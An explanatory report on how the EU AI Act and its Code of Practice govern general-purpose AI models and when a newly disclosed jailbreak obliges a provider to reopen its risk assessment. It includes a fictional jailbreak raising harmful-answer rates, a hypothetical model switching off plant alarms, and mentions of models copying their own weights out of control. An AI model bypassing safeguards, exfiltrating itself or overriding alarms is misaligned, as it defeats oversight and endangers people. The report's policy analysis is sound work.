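# General-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, and their review after new vulnerabilities are disclosed

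## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts take effect in stages between 2025 and 2028. Most of the Act covers AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large trained networks that companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral develop and that many products run on. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises these companies through its AI Office.

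People keep finding flaws in a model after its release, such as a prompt that gets past its refusals or dangerous behaviour that no test had caught. Under EU law, no authority approves a model before release, so there is no approval to suspend when someone finds such a flaw. A review can mean either that the company reopens its own assessment of the model's risks or that the Commission investigates. Whether either is required depends first on which rules apply to the model.

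### Models, systems and providers

*Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it online, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. It sets no numerical threshold, and a company cannot easily check whether its own model displays "significant generality".

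Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because those tasks are narrow. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

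Under the Act, a model becomes an AI system when someone adds an interface, instructions, filters and often connections to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on the GPT models. The distinction divides duties between companies. If a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on one of Anthropic's models, the bank is responsible for the tool and Anthropic for the model. A weakness in the model affects the bank's tool and every other product built on that model, but only Anthropic can retrain it.

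A company that supplies both the model and the system, as OpenAI does, has both sets of duties. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that a company that builds its own model into a system it markets has also placed the model on the market.

Who must comply depends on how the Act defines "provider" and "placing on the market". A provider is a company, person or public body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The Commission's examples include a programming interface, a download from a public repository, a cloud service and a mobile app. Providers based outside the EU are also covered, and must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.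 A developer that sells its model only outside the EU still becomes a provider if a customer brings a product containing the model into the EU, unless the developer has clearly ruled out use there. As a rule of thumb, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which few modifications do.

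If a company uses a model internally, the Commission still treats it as on the market when that use is in processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 exempts other internal uses but keeps the relevant duties for the most advanced models. It is unsettled how far those duties apply to a model that a laboratory never releases.

### Two tiers of duties

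Chapter V has an ordinary tier of requirements and a stricter one for models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of products that use the model.

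This standard is relative. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time and does not tie it to a fixed set of abilities. The definition also leaves out some real problems. For example, nearly all language models, large and small, sometimes invent citations. This is a nuisance and occasionally worse, but it is hard to call it specific to the most capable models.

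Four duties apply to every provider, in both tiers. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, a provider must:

- write technical documentation that covers the model's training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, keep it up to date, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough current information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties;
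- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightsholders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines describes the two files. The file for the authorities covers the model's architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The file for downstream firms covers matters such as intended tasks and technical requirements for integration. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties if the models do not present systemic risk.

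None of this requires a provider to look for weaknesses, fix them, or report them to the authorities. If someone discloses a flaw in an ordinary-tier model, Article 53 seems to require at most that the provider correct its documentation, because downstream firms need to know the model's limitations and a serious new weakness is a limitation.

The stricter tier is where risk comes in. *Article 55* of the European Union's Act adds four more duties. The provider must:

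- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents, and report them and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

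A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, bears most directly on the first two duties. It may also bear on the fourth, cybersecurity, because recital 115 includes the circumvention of safety measures, along with model theft, among the things providers should guard against.

Article 55 does not explicitly require providers to reassess a model when someone discloses a new vulnerability. The case for such a duty rests on Recital 114, which calls on providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously. Under the Commission's guidelines, this work runs through the model's whole lifecycle, from the start of its main training run, with lighter measures all the time and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. This is probably the only reading that makes sense for products that people use for months or years after release,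 but it leaves open how large a discovery has to be before the lighter measures are no longer enough.

### Counting the compute

There is no settled way to measure whether a model is among the most advanced, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the guidelines' figure for counting as a general-purpose model.

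For a large language model of the dense kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the guidelines give an approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Running one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to see how each parameter should change costs about four more. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

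6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 3.6 times the threshold. The Commission allows a 30 per cent error in these estimates, and even at the low end, about 2.5 × 10^25, this model belongs in the stricter tier. It passes the threshold after roughly 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through its training. The provider has to notify the Commission before then, within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. Because companies allocate their computers well in advance, the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main training run begins.

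A model's size alone does not determine whether it passes the lower threshold. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and leaves it below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but passes, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

When calculating whether a model meets the 10^25 threshold, a provider must count later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate training data that is not public. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It does not have to count testing, or the training of a "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller model, a process called distillation. A distilled model could therefore gain much of its parent's ability and stay below the threshold, in which case the Commission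 would have to designate it individually for the stricter duties to apply.

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the stricter duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. The provider cannot rely on safeguards to make its case, because in the Commission's view a model with good mitigations still poses the risks they are meant to manage.

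The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice described below, doubt that 10^25 is still the right threshold. In a statement at the start of the chapter, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would face the stricter duties, and pointed to estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the number, hear challenges quickly, or look at capabilities directly. The Commission can change the threshold, but the text of the Act still had 10^25 in late July 2026. A low threshold has the advantage of putting more models under a continuing duty to assess, but it also stretches the AI Office's resources. The same experts thought the office's safety unit needed to grow to 100 staff.

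### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is meant to clarify what vague terms like "adequate" and "without undue delay" require of companies. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its Safety and Security chapter is for those in the stricter tier. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

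Signing the Code is voluntary and has modest legal effect. If European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard for these duties, a provider that meets it will have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities must start by assuming that the provider complies with whatever the standard covers. The Code gives no such presumption. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026 that amends the Act, confirms this in its preamble. It also removes the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through a formal implementing act.

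When it checks signatories' compliance, the Commission will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code, and it may count their adherence in their favour when it sets a fine. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must show by other means that it meets them, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's point by point. It can also expect more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

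In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list either. These four companies have not promised to follow the Code's rules on when to reopen a risk assessment, but the rules are still a guide to what the Commission considers adequate.

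Signatories in the stricter tier have to identify systemic risks in two ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they compile and examine an inventory of whatever risks their model might pose, and they also take on the risks that an appendix to the Code specifies in advance. There are four of these, and signatories must always assess them:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**: the model makes it easier for someone to cause an attack or accident with such materials.
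- **Loss of control**: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence**: the model enables large-scale or sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation**: the model serves to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups, or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports a Commission list that adds threats to fundamental rights to these four. The Act's general definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, so a signatory has to consider them in its open-ended search, but they are not part of the fixed set. This distinction affects how a signatory responds to a new flaw. If a new jailbreak yields instructions for making a pathogen, the signatory already has an assessment of that risk and can check whether its conclusions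 still hold. If the flaw leads to another kind of harm, the signatory may first have to decide whether the risk is systemic.

### What "trustworthy" means here

EU documents on AI often use the word "trustworthy", and the Omnibus still gives the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy AI" as one of the Act's aims. The term comes from voluntary ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the Commission had appointed. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

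A fair amount of this later became law for high-risk AI systems, a category that covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Act has articles on human oversight, data quality, accuracy and robustness for these systems. Very little of it became law for general-purpose models. Their providers must meet transparency requirements through the documentation and the training summary. Robustness requirements, in the form of adversarial testing and cybersecurity, apply only to the stricter tier. The only environmental requirement is to record energy consumption in the technical file, and providers need not reduce it. Chapter V has no general requirement that a model be fair, accurate or reliable, so showing that a model is untrustworthy in the everyday sense does not by itself show that its provider broke the law.

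### The timetable and the 2026 Omnibus

The duties for models began to apply a year before anyone could enforce them. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had formal powers to investigate and to fine. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes the dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases they do not resolve.

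| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55, for models placed on the market from that day |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (added by the Omnibus) |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
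| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for high-risk AI systems in listed uses, such as recruitment (postponed by the Omnibus) |
| 2 August 2028 | Main rules for high-risk AI systems within regulated products (postponed by the Omnibus) |

News reports about the EU "delaying the AI Act" refer to the last two rows. The Omnibus postponed the dates for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Most of the rules for these systems would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the postponement does not affect when enforcement against model providers starts.

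One change in the Omnibus affects models indirectly. The AI Office was already responsible for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It now has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It also supervises AI systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. When a flaw affects both a model and the same group's chatbot, the AI Office will usually be able to examine both.

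Older models have a later deadline. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models in the stricter tier. All three were already on the market, so their providers have until August 2027 to make them comply with the Act. If a researcher discloses a serious weakness in one of them before then, the Commission will have less legal power over the provider than it would with a newer model.

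### From a vulnerability to a serious incident

Four terms for things going wrong recur in this field, and Article 3 defines only the last of them. A vulnerability is a weakness in a model or its safeguards that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. A failure mode is a way in which the model behaves harmfully or wrongly, and it needs no attacker. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. A serious incident has actually led, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

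- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Suppose a model helps run a water-treatment plant. If a researcher finds that a certain string of text makes the model reveal how to override the plant's controls, that is a vulnerability. If the operators notice that the model sometimes switches off alarms it classifies as false, that is a failure mode. If an intruder uses the researcher's string to get into the controls but an engineer cuts the connection in time, that is a near miss. The reporting duty in Article 55 would apply only if there were a serious incident, such as the intruder poisoning the water and making people seriously ill.

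Article 3 defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, and the AI Office applies the definition to models by analogy. The AI Office also counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters to somewhere outside its developer's control. A provider therefore has to report such a theft even if no one has been hurt. Harm to fundamental rights is also a broad category, so a flaw that makes a model disclose personal data could arguably qualify without any physical injury. A jailbreak that people merely share online most likely does not qualify.

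If an event is less than a serious incident, the Act only requires a provider in the stricter tier to keep evaluating the model and assessing and mitigating its risks. Under the Code, some near misses are also a reason for signatories to re-examine their whole approach to risk.

Providers do not need a licence to release a general-purpose AI model. A provider in the stricter tier notifies the Commission that its model exists, and a signatory also sends the AI Office a report, before release, on why it considers the risks acceptable. The provider does not need approval of either the notification or the report before it releases the model. By contrast, some high-risk AI systems must pass an assessment by an independent body before they go on sale.

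Chapter V lets the Commission reopen one kind of favourable decision, which concerns classification. When the Commission accepts that a model above 10^25 FLOP does not belong in the stricter tier, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It could do so if evidence showed that the model is far more capable than its provider had argued. A new way around the model's safeguards should not be enough on its own, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for leaving the stricter tier.

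## The Code of Practice: when a finished risk assessment must be reopened

A new way around a model's safeguards can oblige a signatory of the Code of Practice to reopen its own risk assessment. This is the closest EU law comes to a review triggered by a newly disclosed vulnerability. The rules are in the Safety and Security chapter, which has ten commitments, each with numbered measures. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states at the outset that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a company could in theory follow every step below and still be in breach.

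A signatory writes a Framework for the whole company and a Model Report for each model (or for several, if they only make sense together). The Framework sets out how the company tests models, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a Model Report must justify accepting the model's risks and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The provider therefore drafts part of the test for reopening its assessment before anyone has found a flaw.

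### The full assessment and the lighter checks

The full assessment in Measure 1.2 has four steps:

1. The signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, the four fixed ones and any others, and writes scenarios of how each harm could come about.
2. It analyses each risk. It gathers outside information, tests the model, traces the path from the model to the harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or just a word such as "moderate".
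3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If the answer is no, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

The signatory decides whether risks are acceptable using risk tiers that it defines in its Framework. Each tier is a measurable level of ability, and each of the four specified risks must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests advanced models, includes a tier for cyber offence. A model reaches this tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

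The signatory must include a safety margin that accounts for the possibility that people will get around the safeguards, so it can't treat jailbreaks as unforeseeable. If the first effective jailbreak invalidates the whole justification, the margin was probably too thin.

The signatory may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model while its risks are unacceptable. If the model is already on sale, Measure 4.2 lists restriction, withdrawal and recall as possible responses, to be used "as necessary".

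Full assessments take a lot of time, so between them signatories run lighter tests, often automated ones, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their Frameworks. In METR's example, the developer tests the model at each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and after each later phase of training. It also tests the model before giving it new tools or giving more teams access to it. The developer does or measures all of these things itself. The example does not include a trigger for reports from outsiders who have broken the safeguards, and the Code does not require one.

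The signatory then broadens its assessment, deepens it, or carries out the full one, depending on what it learns from the lighter tests, the monitoring after release and any serious incidents. It must carry out a full assessment before release and whenever the conditions of Measure 7.6, described below, are met. It can reuse any part of its earlier work that is still sound.

### How a finding reaches the provider

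Most outside discoveries would reach the provider through what the Code calls post-market monitoring. Under Measure 3.5, a signatory must gather information after release to see whether a risk might no longer be acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The Future of Life Institute's edition lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), support for academic research, and monitoring public forums, code repositories and known malware. The signatory must take the list into account, but no single method is compulsory.

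Two other parts of the measure are firmer. One requires signatories that run their own products on the model to monitor it in those products. This covers a company's own chatbot, but much less of what happens when customers run the model in their own products.

A signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The terms of access must protect good-faith testers from retaliation. Testing the version with the fewest safeguards indicates which capabilities a successful jailbreak would expose. If evaluators find that this version can't do much harm, a jailbreak of the public version matters less. The signatory doesn't have to provide this access for a model that qualifies as no riskier than one it has already assessed.

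Model developers wanted this part of the Code to be looser. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for flexibility over monitoring techniques, particularly those that extend to finished products. The final text lists the techniques only as examples, but it still requires companies to monitor their own products.

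### The test in Measure 7.6

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. The update has to rest on a new full assessment. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions that the provider listed in its own Model Report has come about;
- the model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances (what its tools and set-up allow it to do) have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
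- the way people use the model or build it into products has changed materially or will do so;
- serious incidents or near misses have occurred with this model or a similar one;
- developments have materially undermined the link between the provider's tests and real-world behaviour, materially improved the available testing methods, or otherwise suggested that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

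The five grounds don't specifically mention a new way to bypass the safeguards. It would fall under the first if the provider had listed it, and otherwise most naturally under the last. It is less clear whether it counts as a near miss. If a criminal uses a jailbreak and a filter blocks the answer at the last moment, that is surely a near miss, but a researcher who demonstrates the same jailbreak without intending harm has probably not come near an incident. Since the five grounds are only examples, a provider can't rely on the omission, though a lawyer arguing against reopening the assessment would cite it first.

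The deadline for the update depends on what caused it. If the provider learns of new grounds for an update, it should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of them. If the provider plans a change to the model that calls for an update, it must complete the new assessment and the report before the changed version goes on the market. The later section on unannounced updates covers how providers disclose such changes in practice.

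A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, even if no event has prompted an update. It is excused if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk. A model qualifies as similarly safe or safer if it scores no higher than an already assessed model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and nothing else suggests that it is materially riskier.

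A signatory sends an update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, meaning approving it under the company's own procedures. To make a release easier, the signatory can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report immediately. The update includes a changelog explaining what changed and why.

### When the Framework itself needs a review

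Measure 1.3 has the same kind of trigger for the Framework. A signatory must assess its Framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or the signatory's adherence to it. Otherwise, it must do so every 12 months, counted from the model's release. The signatory checks whether its processes suit its models, both as people use them now and as it expects them to be used over the next 12 months, and looks for times it failed to follow its own rules. If it has failed and might do so again, it must make a plan to fix the problem.

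For this measure, the Future of Life Institute's text does mention safeguards, giving as one example that safety or security measures "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". The drafters evidently had jailbreaks or something like them in mind, which makes it odder that they left them out of the examples in Measure 7.6. In practice, the division probably depends on scale. A vulnerability in one model's filters calls for an update to that model's report. If the same vulnerability appears in all of a company's models, the fault lies in how the company builds or tests its safeguards, which is a matter for the Framework.

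Some companies already revise their policies more than once a year. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that covers much of the same material, all taking effect within ten weeks, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Each comes with a marked-up comparison to the one before, so readers can check whether the revision tightened or loosened the policy.

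### An invented example

In a fictional example, a signatory sells a model that can provide enough biological information to help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The company discloses this in its Model Report and justifies accepting the risk by citing its safeguards. In its tests, only 5 of 500 harmful requests (1 per cent) got a useful answer. An outside researcher then emails the company a way to bypass the safeguards that works across subjects and phrasings. With this method, 300 of the same 500 requests (60 per cent) get a useful answer.

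To see what that does to the justification, suppose that an attacker needs 20 useful answers and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. The average number of attempts is:

- before the discovery: 20 / 0.01 = 2,000
- after the discovery: 20 / 0.6 ≈ 33

A company that monitors for suspicious accounts has many chances to notice someone who makes 2,000 dangerous requests, but it could easily miss someone who makes 33. The discovery therefore weakens both the filters and the monitoring behind them.

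The company first has to decide when it became aware of the problem, which the Code does not settle. It could count from the day of the email, or from the day a week later when its own staff reproduce the result.

Next, the company has to decide whether the finding materially undermines its justification, which depends largely on what it wrote before release. If its Model Report listed "a success rate above 10 per cent under expert attack" as a condition under which the justification would fail, 60 per cent clearly meets it. If the report listed "a serious failure of safeguards", the company could argue that the condition had not been met, though 60 per cent would be hard to explain away. A different company that had argued in its report that its model knows too little biology to be of any help might reasonably leave its conclusion on biological weapons unchanged, since removing the safeguards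 would not add to what the model knows.

Meanwhile, the model remains vulnerable. Signatories must keep their safeguards adequate throughout a model's life, but the Code sets no deadline for a first fix. The company might tighten its filters, limit biology questions to vetted customers, or take the model offline. In this example, it updates its filters within ten business days, and the attack's success rate falls to 3 per cent.

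On the better reading of the Code, the company can deploy new filters immediately, before it updates the Model Report. The update must come first when a deliberate change triggers it, and adding filters is a deliberate change, but here the researcher's discovery was the trigger. If the filters were the trigger, the company would have to leave the vulnerability open until it finished the update. The argument for acting immediately would be weaker if the repair involved retraining the model and materially changed what it can do.

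The company might also argue, probably wrongly, that at 3 per cent its justification holds again and there is nothing left to report. Its tests missed a weakness that one outsider found, which suggests that the original assessment was inaccurate, and fixing the weakness does not make that assessment accurate. But if the company took this view and reported nothing, hardly anyone outside it would know.

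If the company reopens the assessment, as it should, it has to look at cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control as well as biology, because the method is general. It can keep its old measurements of what the model knows, but it has to retest the safeguards against people who are actively trying to break them. It also has to bring in independent evaluators unless it cannot find qualified ones. An appendix to the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

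If the company takes 5 business days to reproduce the result, 20 for testing, 10 to write and approve the report, and 5 to send it, the AI Office receives the updated Model Report 40 business days, or eight weeks, after the email. Only the 20 days for testing and the 5 for sending come from the Code. The 5 days start once the company's managers have approved the report, and the Code sets no limit on how long the managers can take to approve it.

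The Code does not require the company to tell the AI Office sooner that it is redoing its assessment, unless the flaw has led to a serious incident. In that case, the company must send a first report on the incident within 2 to 15 days. If the researcher is one of the independent evaluators with access under Measure 3.5, the company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. On this timetable, the public could learn of the flaw two weeks before the AI Office gets the updated report.

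The discovery may also affect the company's other models. Some may have had a lighter assessment because they were no riskier than this one, their "safe reference model". If the biological risk is no longer acceptable, this model can no longer be the reference for that risk, and the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

### Who decides what is material

The company in the example judges its own case at nearly every step. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks. It also finds little visibility into how they monitor new findings, pass them up the company and respond to them.

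The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" and "near miss" but not "materially" or "reasonable", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. One way to narrow these terms is to read them in light of the rule's purpose, an approach the Code's preamble supports. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, uses this approach to work out how much detail a provider must give about its model's intended behaviour. Chan concludes that the provider must include whatever could significantly affect the model's systemic risks, because the AI Office needs that information to judge the provider's safeguards. By the same logic, a finding would be material if it could change whether the risks are judged acceptable. A rise from 1 to 60 per cent would then be material for any model whose justification depends on its safeguards. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent might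 be, depending on the safety margin.

A provider must reopen its assessment if the evidence it has on file gives it reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has failed, even if it does not actually believe so. The AI Office could conclude a year later that the provider should have reopened its assessment.

The AI Office would need evidence to reach that conclusion. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety depends on decisions such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that providers do not have to disclose these as decisions. The claim about disclosure is a little too strong for signatories, who must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. But the AI Office has to know that there is something to request, and a decision to leave an assessment closed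 produces no new Model Report to prompt a request.

The Code also leaves unclear who within the company makes that decision. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory can make its heads of research or product responsible for managing risk, as long as an executive who does not run those businesses is responsible for monitoring it. If the two disagree about whether a jailbreak is material, the Code does not specify whose view prevails. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this commitment, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and adds a checklist for companies.

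Outsiders see the least, because signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full account of how the filters work would help anyone trying to get around them. But it also means that a researcher who reports a flaw may never find out whether the company reopened its risk assessment. An employee might know, and the experts who chaired the drafting wanted the AI Office to set up its own whistleblower channel, with the option of reporting anonymously.

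### Fixed dates and industry's objection

Companies objected more to reporting on a fixed schedule than to the events that would trigger a new assessment. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another industry paper in the lobby register, argued that requiring providers to report every six months on the adequacy of their Frameworks and their adherence to them was "not risk-based" and would take engineers and researchers away from safety work to produce redundant documents. It proposed that providers instead update their reports as necessary after "major shifts in a model's risk profile".

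The final Code partly addresses this. Framework assessments are due once a year, and the six-monthly Model Report has the three exceptions described above. The companies had a point, because repeating a report on an unchanged model helps nobody and takes work. But event-based updates only happen if the provider notices the event and accepts that it matters. Fixed dates do not depend on that judgement, which is a good reason to keep some of them in a system where the provider judges almost everything else.

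The exceptions weaken the six-month rule for newly discovered vulnerabilities. A provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, and the discovery of a jailbreak changes only what people know about the model. A provider could therefore decide in March that a jailbreak was not material, and in June leave out the periodic report because the model was unchanged. An appendix to the Code lists a model's vulnerability to the removal of its guardrails under the heading of affordances and other sources of risk, but this does little to prevent the omission, since the vulnerability was there before anyone discovered it. Whether a new flaw in an old model leads to an update depends almost entirely on whether the provider considers it material.

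Near misses were another point of dispute. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked for near-miss reporting to be voluntary, arguing that its scope was unclear and that the Act covers only confirmed incidents. The final Code does not require providers to report near misses separately, but they are still among the grounds for updating a Model Report or assessing a Framework, including when they involve another company's similar model. This seems a sensible compromise, though it depends on providers honestly assessing near misses that they do not have to report.

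### Keeping the Code itself up to date

The Code's list of grounds dates from July 2025, and parts of it will become outdated, as the experts who chaired the drafting expected. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's edition, they called on the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code. They wanted reviews at regular intervals, such as every two years, so that providers would know when to expect changes. They also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately, though "only in very rare and exceptional cases", and continuing guidance from the AI Office between updates.

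The European Commission states that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined process for updates. Emergency updates are harder to reconcile with a voluntary code. When the text changes, the Commission invites signatories to sign the new version, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. If a new kind of attack made the current rules inadequate, the AI Office could draft better ones within weeks but could not make a company sign them.

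Guidance is probably the faster route. The AI Office can issue it without collecting new signatures, and signatories have already agreed to read the chapter in line with any available guidance. A page or two on when a jailbreak is material and how many weeks are reasonable would remove much of the uncertainty in the example above.

### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

Anthropic used this kind of discretion cautiously at the end of November 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for signs of harmful use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for legislation on advanced AI and describes the pause among the steps that the company has taken voluntarily. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay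 for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

The delay in the headlines was a separate decision. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei described this as proactive and not a response to an incident.

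Anthropic has signed the Code, so the release pause looks less voluntary than it does in the essay. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may not release a new model if it finds its safeguards too weak to make the model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 does not yet apply, because a model that has never been on the market has no finished assessment to reopen.

The decision does show how much rests on a standard that the company sets for itself. Amodei's explanation gives no figure for how well the classifiers performed or how well they would need to perform. Here the company's judgement went against its short-term commercial interest, and Amodei called such delays costly. (Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so the cost may be smaller than one would think, though a single morning's trading is weak evidence.)

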